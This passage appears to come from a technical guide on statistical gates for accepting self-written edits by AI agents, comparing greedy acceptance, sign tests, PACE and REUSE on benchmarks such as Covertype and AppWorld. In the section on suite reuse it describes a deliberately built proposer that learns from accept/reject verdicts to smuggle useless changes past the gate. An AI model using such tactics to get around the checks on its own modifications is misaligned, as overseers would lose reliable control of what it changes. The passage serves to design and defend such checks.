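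Tayebati and colleagues' gate for agent-written rules applies a version of this test to at most five replayed sessions. Up to three contain the failure that prompted the rule, and up to two are *protected* sessions, in which the agent did well on some measures. A drop of 0.05 on any measure in any of them blocks the rule, however large the improvement elsewhere.

The best direct evidence that fixing the original failure is not enough comes from 16 runs on three benchmarks, in which the replay gate accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) improved the failure they were written for but damaged something that used to work. One of the worst lowered task completion by 0.60. A gate that re-ran only the original failure would have accepted these 211 as well as the 420, so a third of the rules it accepted would have caused measured damage.

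The 211 is only a rough count of harmful rules. With five measures and up to five sessions, each decision can involve 25 comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 3% chance of showing a drop of 0.05 through luck, a harmless rule would fail 53% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that small changes may be sampling variation, but they did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Many harmful rules may also have passed, because two protected sessions cover very little of what an agent does.

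When no stored session is available, their gate checks whether the failure happens less often over the next three live sessions. This fallback does not check protected work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, it rejected no rules in four runs.

### The total may not fall

A more forgiving rule accepts the candidate if $W \ge L$, so a win can offset a loss. With a small suite, this rule can accept an edit that does real damage. Suppose an edit breaks 8% of tasks and fixes 3%, a true loss of 5 points. On 30 tasks, it causes 2.4 losses and 0.9 wins on average, but the rule still accepts it about 29% of the time. The rule accepts the same edit 8–9% of the time on 100 tasks and about 4% of the time on the shop's 150 tasks.

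In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues strengthen this rule with the two-group condition described earlier. With $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ for the change in passes on the visible tasks and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ for the change on the hidden ones, the gate requires

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

An edit that gains ten passes in one group and loses one in the other fails, so the rule is good at stopping edits tailored to the visible tasks. It is much less effective against useless edits, because an edit can pass by tying in one group and improving in the other. With six discordant tasks in each group, a useless edit passes 33% of the time, almost as often as under greedy acceptance on a single group. If the proposer offers three useless edits in a round, at least one passes about 70% of the time. The algorithm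 also merges all compatible edits that passed in the same round and makes the merged version the next incumbent without comparing it with the current one. Two edits that are harmless separately could conflict, so the shop should test the combination as a new candidate.

Self-Harness ran two attempts per task and applied the rule to the combined passes. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of held-out passes, before and after:

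| Benchmark (held-out attempts) | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 (42) | 17 → 26 | 10 → 16 | 18 → 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified (66) | 23 → 27 | 12 → 26 | 32 → 33 |
| AppWorld (180) | 82 → 99 | 36 → 80 | 74 → 140 |

The totals are somewhat inflated because the gate used these same tasks, and they don't show how many tasks each harness broke. A rise of six passes could come from six wins and no losses, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. It could also come from 14 wins and eight losses, in which case the harness broke eight things that worked, and a result at least that good would happen by chance 14% of the time. These percentages treat the attempts as independent, which two attempts at one task are not. The split between wins and losses hardly affects the evidence that the largest AppWorld gains are real, but it matters for most of the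 other cells.

### Asking for evidence of improvement

A *paired test* accepts the candidate only if a useless edit would rarely do so well. The simplest is the sign test. With $m = W + L$ discordant tasks, it computes the chance of at least $W$ heads in $m$ fair tosses,

$$p = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{k=W}^{m}\binom{m}{k},$$

and accepts if $p$ is below a limit such as 0.05. Five wins and no losses are enough ($p = 0.03$), as are nine wins and two losses. McNemar's test is an approximation for larger numbers. It accepts at the same limit if $W > L$ and $(W-L)^2/(W+L)$ exceeds 2.71. The shop's nine wins and seven losses give 0.25.

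The sign test requires fixing the number of tasks in advance. If someone checks after every ten tasks and stops at the first good result, a useless edit gets several chances to look significant. But running the full suite after a candidate has clearly won or lost wastes money. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) adapts a method from sequential statistics that lets the gate stop at any time.

The method treats the comparison as a series of bets that the candidate will win the next discordant task. Evidence $E$ starts at 1, and the gate stakes half of it each time:

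$$E \leftarrow 1.5\,E \ \text{ after a win}, \qquad E \leftarrow 0.5\,E \ \text{ after a loss}.$$

The gate ignores ties. It accepts the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the edit is useless, each bet is fair and $E$ stays at 1 on average. It can therefore reach 20 at most one time in 20, since otherwise the average would be higher than 1. This guarantee holds no matter when the gate stops, but it applies to each candidate separately, so 20 useless candidates could still produce one false promotion on average.

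Seven straight wins bring the evidence to $1.5^7 \approx 17.1$, which is still below the threshold, so acceptance takes eight. With one loss the candidate needs ten wins (28.8), with two it needs 11, and with three it needs 13. The sign test accepts after five straight wins, and the three extra wins are needed to allow stopping early. The shop's candidate would end with $1.5^9 \times 0.5^7 \approx 0.3$, and the gate would reject it unless its first eight discordant tasks were all wins.

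The rules are easiest to compare on the same suite. Suppose it has 100 tasks, of which 11 are discordant on average. For a useless edit these split evenly. A harmful edit loses 8% of all tasks and wins 3%, and a helpful edit does the reverse. The approximate chances of acceptance are:

| Rule | Useless edit | Harmful edit (−5 points) | Helpful edit (+5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passing task may fail | under 1% | under 0.1% | 5% |
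| Total may not fall | 56% | 8–9% | 95% |
| Two halves: neither falls, one rises | 31% | 3% | 81% |
| Sign test at 5% | 2–3% | under 0.1% | 33% |
| PACE | 1% | under 0.1% | 16% |

Both statistical tests reject most edits that would have raised the success rate by 5 points. This strictness is sensible when proposed edits are plentiful and mostly worthless, because the proposer can try again. A team whose engineers spend a week on each edit may prefer to accept a few useless edits.

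PACE's own experiments used conditions that suit a strict test. ZayxShawn used small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and had a separate model propose one prompt edit per round. The gate scored each edit on 40 school maths problems, and an audit on 120 others measured its real effect. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so exactly one large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 3 to 3.4 edits per run, and 30–42% of these brought no gain on the audit. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each run. Both rules raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance.

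In the second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72–100% brought no gain on the audit, while PACE accepted fewer than one. Most of the greedily accepted edits did little damage. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the largest ended at its starting score, though none of its accepted edits brought a gain on the audit.

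These results support requiring evidence before accepting a change more than they support using a betting test to get it. A sign-type test on a fixed number of problems chose equally well in the first experiment and also accepted fewer than one edit per run in the second, where PACE's advantage was using about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 and greedy acceptance achieved all 18, with some false promotions. This is expected, because if the gate uses each of 40 problems once, the eight wins required to pass are already a 20-point rise, so a 5-point improvement would almost never pass. Later work on longer sequences of changes did not find that such tests beat greedy acceptance.

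Adding tasks doesn't always solve this. With a stake of one half, evidence tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of discordant tasks. Fan and colleagues' agent kept one edit. In its final test, 15.5% of paired episodes changed from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure, so the edit won 57% of the discordant pairs. It was a real improvement of 3.6 points, but at that stake PACE's evidence would shrink on average as episodes were added. With a stake of about 13%, the evidence would tend to grow, reaching 20 after very roughly 1,250 paired episodes.

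### Showing that a change does no harm

A candidate that fails a test for improvement may still be harmless, but an unchanged total doesn't prove it. Suppose 11 of 100 tasks are discordant and the difference in totals is treated as zero, which is approximate because 11 can't split evenly. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.11/100}$, or 3.3 points. At one-sided 95% confidence, the result rules out only losses above about $1.645 \times 3.3 \approx 5.5$ points. A team that reads "no difference" as "no harm" could therefore accept a 4-point regression.

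To claim that an edit does no harm, the shop first has to choose a *margin* $m$, the largest loss it would tolerate. The gate then accepts only if the lower end of the plausible range is above $-m$:

$$d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -m, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(W+L) - \frac{(W-L)^2}{n}}.$$

If the edited agent and the incumbent get different results on 11% of tasks, equal scores meet a 2-point margin only if the suite has at least about 750 tasks. A harmless edit will score slightly below the incumbent about half the time, so the suite needs about 1,700 tasks for such an edit to pass in 80% of attempts. Narrow edits pass more easily because they change fewer results. If no results change, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. The $3/n$ approximation used to size suites for rare behaviours applies here too, so no losses in 100 tasks rules out a loss rate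 above about 3%.

Most edits aim at one kind of request, so the shop can require improvement on that kind and no harm on the others. The refund rule's jump from 25% to 75% on damaged-goods tasks adds only 2 points overall, which 150 random tasks would rarely detect. But on 15 damaged-goods tasks it should produce about eight wins and one loss, enough to pass the sign test ($p = 0.02$). On 15 tasks where policy requires a return, the same rule should produce about five losses and one win. An edit with no effect would do at least that badly 11% of the time, so this result wouldn't prove harm, but it would be a reason to run more tasks of that kind. The damaged-goods tasks must come from the frozen suite, not the development tasks.

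Fan and colleagues use this division in their weight-editing agent, which had a clear fault. In its opening practice episodes, 1,366 of 4,418 steps ended without an action because the model reached the reply length limit while still deliberating. Each "night" the agent could edit its weights and test the edited version against the previous one. The test reported any difference within two standard errors as noise. Before keeping an edit, the agent could request one confirmation on 256 reserved tasks. It was instructed to keep the edit only if the targeted fault had clearly decreased and the task completion rate had not clearly fallen.

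The agent kept one edit in four nights. In the confirmation test, wasted steps fell by 6.3 points (standard error 1.1) and completed tasks rose by 3.9 (standard error 2.1). Only the fall in wasted steps passed the two-standard-error rule, so the rise in completions alone would not have justified the edit. In a later test on fresh tasks with 48 seeds each, however, completion rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. On two other nights the agent found no edit worth confirming. On the remaining night, the rise in completed tasks in the agent's own tests never exceeded the noise limit. The reserved tasks showed no gain, and the agent withdrew the edit.

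The protection against harm was weaker than the test for improvement. With a standard error of 2.1 points, a measured fall of 4 points in completed tasks would still have counted as noise. The agent also made the final decision, although it could not choose the reserved tasks or practice on them. The shop should leave that decision to the gate and set an explicit margin. Only one edit was kept, which is too few to show how often this procedure would accept a harmful one.

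### Running each task more than once

Some discordant tasks have nothing to do with the edit. If both versions succeed on a task with probability $p$, a single run of each gives different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% for a task that passes 90% of the time. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. With $k$ runs of each version per task, the variance of the measured difference is approximately

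$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_t^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variation between runs of the same task and $\sigma_t^2$ is how much the edit's true effect varies between tasks. Repeats shrink only the run-to-run part. Four runs of 100 tasks are not as good as one run of 400, and the calculation should treat the task as the unit. Tayebati and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both do this when they compute their intervals.

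The refund rule helps some kinds of request and hurts others, so its measured effect depends on which tasks are drawn. With 150 randomly drawn tasks, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 1.1 points, slightly larger than the 1-point loss the gate is meant to detect. Fixing the number of tasks of each type and weighting the results avoids most of this error, because the result no longer depends on how many damaged-vase requests happen to be drawn. In other cases, more repeats are needed. An earlier test of the household agent used eight seeds per task, and almost all the variation came from the seeds, so the researchers increased the number to 48.

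Repeats also allow a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in *all k trials*, often written pass^k. Two agents with the same 70% success rate can score very differently on it. If one always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, its score over four trials is 70%. If the other has a 70% chance on every task, its score is $0.7^4$, or 24%. A customer who contacts the shop twice about the same problem would get the same result from the first agent, but might not from the second. The measure is useful for tasks where failure is serious, but it is sensitive to small changes in the success rate. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time passes all four trials only 66% of the time.

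With their whole system running, Tayebati and colleagues found that the score over four trials was higher in 12 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other four. Only three comparisons showed a larger gain in this score than in first-attempt success, so the system made the agents somewhat better overall without making them especially consistent.

### How much the gate itself contributes

A gate takes time and money, so it matters whether ungated agents do worse. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) compared several methods that add learned text to an agent's instructions. In the paper's own method, RSEA, the model rewrites a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook after each round of practice. RSEA continues from the new version if the validation score has not fallen, but selects it for final use only if the score is higher than all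 earlier scores. If no version beats the plain agent, RSEA returns the plain agent.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping benchmark, the plain agent scored 0.43. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as it works and has no gate, scored 0.14. RSEA's gate prevented a bad outcome by rejecting every version RSEA proposed, since all of them did worse than the plain agent on the validation tasks. RSEA therefore fell back to the plain agent and scored 0.44, and the difference from 0.43 is chance.

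But the two methods also differ in what notes they write and how they write them, so the collapse can't be attributed to the missing gate alone. Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from successful runs and has no held-out check either, had the best score on WebShop (0.46). It also had the best score on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 51.7% against 41.7% for the plain agent.

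A more direct comparison is between RSEA with and without its held-out check, with everything else unchanged. On household tasks, the version without the check scored 100% on the tasks used for selection and 66.7% on the test. The version with the check scored 67.3% on the test, and the plain agent scored 63.6%. The two RSEA versions were thus almost equally good, although Nguyen and colleagues present the 33-point drop in the unchecked version's score as severe overfitting. The drop does show that the selection score was useless as a measure of quality.

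A strictly higher validation score doesn't guarantee a better agent either. RSEA's best validation score on τ-bench rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but the selected version passed 24 of 60 test tasks, one fewer than the plain agent. The claim that such a gate can't make the agent worse holds only for the validation tasks.

The self-healing harness experiments also don't show whether the acceptance test itself improves performance. Agents using the harness had a higher task-completion score than unmodified ones in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the confidence intervals excluded zero. But the harness also detects failures and lets the agent write rules, and Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepted those rules without testing them, which they name as the main missing comparison. The PACE experiments do isolate the acceptance rule by keeping everything else the same, but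 they cover only small models and prompt edits.

Checking every edit carefully may not stop the agent from getting worse over time. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna with the harness scored 0.017 higher than the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks. By the last quarter it scored 0.016 lower, and the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, though each had passed the gate. This was the only statistically clear decline among five configurations with such data, so it may be partly chance. The rules may have conflicted, or their growing number may have distracted the model. A second check replays stored cases under the whole rule set, but it tests for a drop of 0.05 in any one case and could not detect a smaller decline spread over many tasks. The shop's margin has the same weakness, since ten accepted edits that each lose half a point add up to a 5-point loss. Comparing each candidate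 with a version from several promotions ago, as well as with the incumbent, gives such losses time to become large enough to measure.

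## What happens when the same suite is used for many changes

The error rates in the last section are for a single candidate on an unused suite. The shop's gate will test dozens of candidates on the same 150 tasks, and each candidate it accepts becomes the incumbent in the next comparison. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons why such a loop promotes changes that don't help: the gate may choose the best of several candidates, it makes many decisions, and the proposer's later edits depend on the gate's earlier decisions.

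### Choosing the best and testing often

Suppose the proposer writes four edits at a time and none of them has any effect. If 11% of tasks are discordant, each measured difference has a standard error of 2.7 points on 150 tasks. The highest of four independent measurements would be on average 1.03 standard errors above the true value, but these four share the error in the incumbent's score because every candidate is compared with it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that this shared error made up about half of the variance when a model wrote several versions of one instruction. The best of four useless edits would then look about $1.03 \times 2.7 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 2$ points better than the incumbent, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

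Acceptance makes the error worse, because a harmful edit passes only when random error in its measured score outweighs the harm. An edit that lowers the true score by 2.7 points, which is one standard error, passes greedy acceptance 16% of the time. When it passes, it appears to gain 1.4 points on average, so the log records a small improvement even though the agent got worse.

The more edits are tested, the more likely the gate is to accept a useless one. A gate that accepts a useless edit 5% of the time will accept at least one of 20 useless edits with probability 64%, and at least one of 50 with probability 92%. The usual correction divides the overall limit on this probability among the planned tests. With 50 edits and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each test is 0.1%, and an edit with no losses needs ten wins instead of five to pass a sign test.

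### What accept and reject give away

Those two errors would occur even if every candidate were tested on fresh tasks. Reusing the suite adds adaptive overfitting, in which the agent comes to fit the particular tasks in the suite. This can happen even when the proposer sees neither the tasks nor the scores.

Some wording changes have no effect on true performance but each alter the results of six suite tasks at random. Greedy acceptance lets 34% of them through, and those that pass win on average 2.7 more tasks than they lose. After about 15 attempts, five of these changes are in the rule file. If they affect different tasks, the suite score has risen by almost 14 tasks, or 9 points, while the agent's true success rate is still 70%. The 9 points would vanish on a fresh suite, but on the old one they stay in the incumbent's score, and the next edit starts from that inflated score.

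Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that does this deliberately. It attaches an irrelevant change to a small real improvement, sized so that the gate accepts the pair only if the irrelevant change happens to raise the suite score. After enough acceptances, the proposer has identified which irrelevant changes raise the score. It then submits more of all of them at once, with no real improvement, and the gate accepts unless its threshold has risen steeply enough with each promotion. The proof relies on artificial scores and a proposer that has access to the thresholds. An ordinary proposer would exploit the leak mostly by accident.

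The size of the leak has a limit, because there are only so many answers the gate can give. Twenty accept-or-reject answers can form $2^{20}$ histories, about a million. If nothing else about the suite reaches the proposer, the loop can end in at most a million versions of the agent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, then covers all of them at once. With 95% confidence, no version's score on $n$ tasks exceeds its true success rate by more than

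$$\sqrt{\frac{20\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}},$$

which is 24 points for 150 tasks and 3 points for 10,000.

Earlier work on data analysis tried to limit what each answer reveals. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues (2015) draws on differential privacy, which adds noise so that no answer depends much on any single test case. Blum and Hardt's Ladder (2015), designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the best so far. A gate that returns one word per candidate releases less than either, but the calculation above still applies to it.

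These bounds describe the worst case, and Sun and colleagues note that studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows. One study they cite, *What Fits (into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), by Bertran, Roth and Wu, is about AI agents that do machine-learning research. Its title refers to the idea that a change with a short description has little room to store facts about particular test tasks. By this reasoning, overfitting should be less of a concern for a one-line rule than for a rule file that has grown for a year.

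### How large the inflation gets

Hu and Tang measured the effect directly by letting Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by what the customer wants (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best new version if it beat the current one on a selection set that stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then measured each version's real accuracy on 600 other items that the loop never used.

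In the runs where the researchers scored every candidate on those 600 items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On TREC, 75–100% of first-round candidates were improvements. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites beat their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger and newer proposers did little better. Most of a mature agent's proposals are therefore likely to be harmful, so the gate's mistakes do more damage.

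The researchers pre-registered the main study, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing before the runs. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. *Inflation* is a version's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the unused items.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
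| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

Under greedy acceptance, the final score was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, 5 to 12 points with 64, and 1 to 5 points with 256. The inflation for a suite of 150 is probably somewhere between the results for 64 and 256. In the greedy 16-item loops on Banking77, measured accuracy rose by 12.5 points while actual accuracy fell slightly.

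The worst-case bound allows far more inflation than this. Each round had five possible outcomes (keep the incumbent or take one of four candidates), so over 20 rounds the bound is 26 points on 256 items. On 16 items it exceeds 100 points and is uninformative. Even so, the actual inflation on a small suite was enough to make an improvement appear where there was none.

These loops start from a one-sentence instruction, which makes them look more successful than a mature agent's loop would be. Hu and Tang therefore restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction that one of its earlier runs had produced. Over eight runs with 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

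The prompt optimiser GEPA showed the same gap in the validation scores it uses to choose among prompts. Starting from a strong program with 16 validation items, its validation scores rose by 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. (The gains in GEPA's own paper were measured on separate test sets, so this doesn't contradict them.) A larger validation set made the measured gains more accurate but didn't detectably improve the final prompts. For the same number of evaluations, GEPA could try about ten times as many candidates with 16 items as with 256, and the extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choices.

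### Why stricter rules did not produce better agents

In the same study, Hu and Tang tried three rules that required more evidence before accepting a change. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third estimated each candidate's likely real effect, using a pilot run to learn how good proposals usually are.

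None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1) and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2), so neither is clearly worse. McNemar's test was too strict for so few items. It accepted only three changes across 32 runs, and its average real gain was 2.0 points, compared with 7.2 for greedy acceptance.

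McNemar's test compares more favourably with greedy acceptance when there are 64 items. Greedy acceptance accepted 111 changes, of which 34 were harmful, while the test accepted 28, of which five were harmful. The average real gain was 9.3 points with greedy acceptance and 7.7 with the test. A team that values a stable agent might well accept the smaller gain, and with 150 tasks the gain lost by using the stricter method would probably be smaller still.

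PACE, the betting test from the last section, looked much better in its own experiments, mostly because the setup was different. ZayxShawn's first experiment included one very large planted improvement and no worthwhile changes after it, so a strict gate lost nothing by rejecting everything else. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs with the Qwen2.5 models, the first accepted rewrite brought about half of the final gain or less. The rest came in smaller steps, which a strict test on a small set tends to miss.

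In both studies, greedy acceptance let in many useless or harmful edits. The results differ on how much this lowers the agent's performance when there are no improvements to find. Hu and Tang's exploratory Banking77 runs lost 5.4 points, but their pre-registered runs lost only 0.6. They scored the published PACE test only on isolated decisions with fresh items, not over a whole run on a reused set. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points per decision and PACE gained 0.02. With 128 items, greedy acceptance gained 0.50 and PACE gained 0.43.

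Improving each decision in isolation may not improve the whole run, because an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half of the run. By then, a candidate that doesn't inherit that luck has to be about 13 points better to tie. Greedy acceptance thus becomes stricter without being designed to, which Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. Their data are consistent with this explanation, since the gains from changes accepted later in a run were overstated by less than fresh items would predict. However, they did not isolate the cause.

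An exploratory test on TREC supports the same conclusion. With a new 64-item set for every round, greedy acceptance made twice as many changes, a larger share of them were harmful, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. This is weak evidence, because there were only three runs and the fresh-set runs had fewer valid candidates per round, but it is still a warning against combining a new set every round with a gate that accepts any rise in the score.

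### An error budget that covers every possible history

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, aims for a stronger guarantee of 95% confidence that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. This requires that the suite be a random sample not used in development, and that the proposer learn nothing from it except which candidate, if any, the gate promoted.

The derivation starts with one possible history of verdicts, such as "reject, accept, reject". Once the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, that history determines what the proposer writes next. The next candidate therefore depends on the suite only through those verdicts, and an ordinary sign test of it is valid. Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so REUSE sets aside part of the error allowance for each possible history.

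Suppose the gate tests $K$ candidates a round and has made $p$ promotions before round $t$. The promotions could have fallen in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of the $K$ candidates, which makes $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ histories. Each leads to $K$ new comparisons, so there are $N = K \cdot K^p\binom{t-1}{p}$ comparisons to cover. With an overall error level $\alpha$, every one of them receives

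$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{N} \times \frac{1}{t(t+1)} \times \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

Adding up the allowances of all $N$ comparisons cancels the $N$. The second fraction sums to 1 over all rounds and the third sums to 1 over all promotion counts, so the total never exceeds $\alpha$, however long the run is. REUSE uses part of each allowance for the sign test and the rest for a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

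For the shop, take $\alpha = 0.05$, one candidate a round, and half of each allowance for the test. In round 1, $\delta = 0.05 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.0125$, so the test has 0.00625 to spend. Eight wins without a loss have probability $2^{-8} \approx 0.0039$ under a useless edit, which is enough, while seven are not. In round 10 after two promotions, there are $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ possible histories, and

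$$\delta = \frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 36} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-6}.$$

Half of this is just above $2^{-21}$, so the candidate needs 21 clean wins.

| Round | Promotions so far | Error level for the test | Wins needed with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00625 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.000035 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00011 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0000005 | 21 |

In round 10 after two promotions, a candidate that breaks no tasks needs 21 wins, and one that breaks five needs 36. Testing four candidates a round instead of one raises the 21 to 27, so the shop should choose among candidates on development tasks and run only one on the suite.

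Even then, a small suite runs out of room. The shop's agent fails 45 of the 150 tasks at the start. If it earns one promotion in round 1 with eight clean wins and another in round 5 with the 15 it needs then, 22 failures remain. The candidate in round 10 has to fix 21 of them without breaking anything. With 100 tasks and the same starting success rate, only seven failures would be left and a third promotion in round 10 would be impossible. (This assumes that results repeat exactly from run to run.)

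Sun and colleagues show that some threshold growth of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of rules, since their deliberate proposer defeats any rule in the class whose threshold rises too slowly. Less demanding alternatives remain vulnerable to such a proposer. The statistical Gödel machine, or SGM (Wu and colleagues, 2025), divides one error budget over a whole run, and an even split over 50 candidates would require ten clean wins per candidate, regardless of earlier results. Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also uses an overall budget. Sun and colleagues object that such methods treat each candidate as independent of the suite, which stops being true after the first verdict.

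They make a related objection to sealed audits, which keep the evaluation data away from the proposer. Their examples are *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit Is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) and the hidden test that Guo and colleagues used in the Atari experiments. Sealing the data prevents direct copying, but each verdict still reveals a little about the data. A sealed set used to decide what gets promoted is therefore a frozen suite in the sense used here, while an audit set reveals nothing because no decision depends on it.

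### 2,000 examples are not 100 agent tasks

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a small machine-learning program. The suite had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the researchers used another 50,000 to measure the real effect of every promotion. The table gives some of the results from 30 runs at each suite size.

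| Rule | Real gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions / all | Real gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 points | 75 / 390 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 6.45 | 4 / 193 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Error budget split evenly | 2.35 | 0 / 38 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 / 97 | 7.19 | 0 |

REUSE made no false promotions, while nearly a fifth of greedy acceptance's promotions were false at the smaller size, yet both methods ended with equally good programs. The worst greedy promotion made the program 0.89 points worse, but later promotions made up for such losses. After 200 rounds, the total gain measured on the suite was only 0.43 points too high. On a suite this large, REUSE gives the operator a reliable record of which changes helped, but it doesn't improve the final system.

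REUSE's advantage over the evenly split budget is also smaller than it seems. In the main experiment, the proposer developed a draft on 20,000 development examples and sent it to the suite only after it looked clearly better on those examples. In a later set of ten runs with the same settings, the suite was used about four times per run, so the error allowance could not shrink much. When Sun and colleagues removed the draft stage and tested a candidate in every round, REUSE made one promotion per run on 2,000 examples, slightly fewer than the evenly split budget. Most of the difference between 2.35 and 7.02 points therefore seems to come from screening drafts on the development examples.

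The screening can't fully replace the test. With only 500 development examples and a looser screen, REUSE's test rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no real gain. Without the test, the same loop made six false promotions in ten runs. Here too, the final gains with and without the test were statistically indistinguishable.

A suite of 100 agent tasks is in a different position. Fifteen clean wins are 0.75 points on 2,000 examples and 15 points on 100 tasks. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest improvement their test can reliably detect,

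$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the share of discordant tasks. With $d = 0.11$, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 450 tasks in round 1 and about 1,300 in round 10 after two promotions. Agents are also noisier than these programs, whose predictions the researchers computed once and stored. A shop with 150 tasks can afford this guarantee for one or two large improvements. What it can copy from Covertype at any size is the habit of doing most of the searching on development tasks and using the suite rarely.

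### When each change passed but the total did not

A run with few false promotions can still end badly if small losses add up. This may be why one agent in Tayebati and colleagues' self-healing harness lost its lead over the unmodified agent as its rules grew from 13 to 70. That growth raised the number of pairs of rules that can interact from 78 to 2,415, far more than a handful of replayed sessions can test.

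The design already limits how much space a long rule list takes up. The agent's standing instructions contain only an index of the rule files, and the agent opens a file when it judges that it needs one, though the opened text still takes up space in the conversation. Rules can also be retired, so the shop could test the removal of old rules like any other candidate change. A removal that passes the no-harm test leaves a shorter file and fewer rules that could interact.

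Adding up the measured gains of accepted edits won't reveal a slow decline, because each gain carries its own selection error. Adding up cautious lower bounds understates the total gain. In Sun and colleagues' later runs on 2,000 examples, the bounds for the individual promotions added up to a guaranteed gain of 0.74 points, when the real gain was 6.38. They recommend also comparing the current system directly with the starting one, which requires one margin of error instead of one for every promotion. The shop should keep the original agent in working order, with its tools and rule file, and run it against the current agent after every few promotions.

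### Keeping the suite informative

That comparison is most useful on the audit set, where selection hasn't inflated the scores. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the 16-item loop used to test its candidates. The average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

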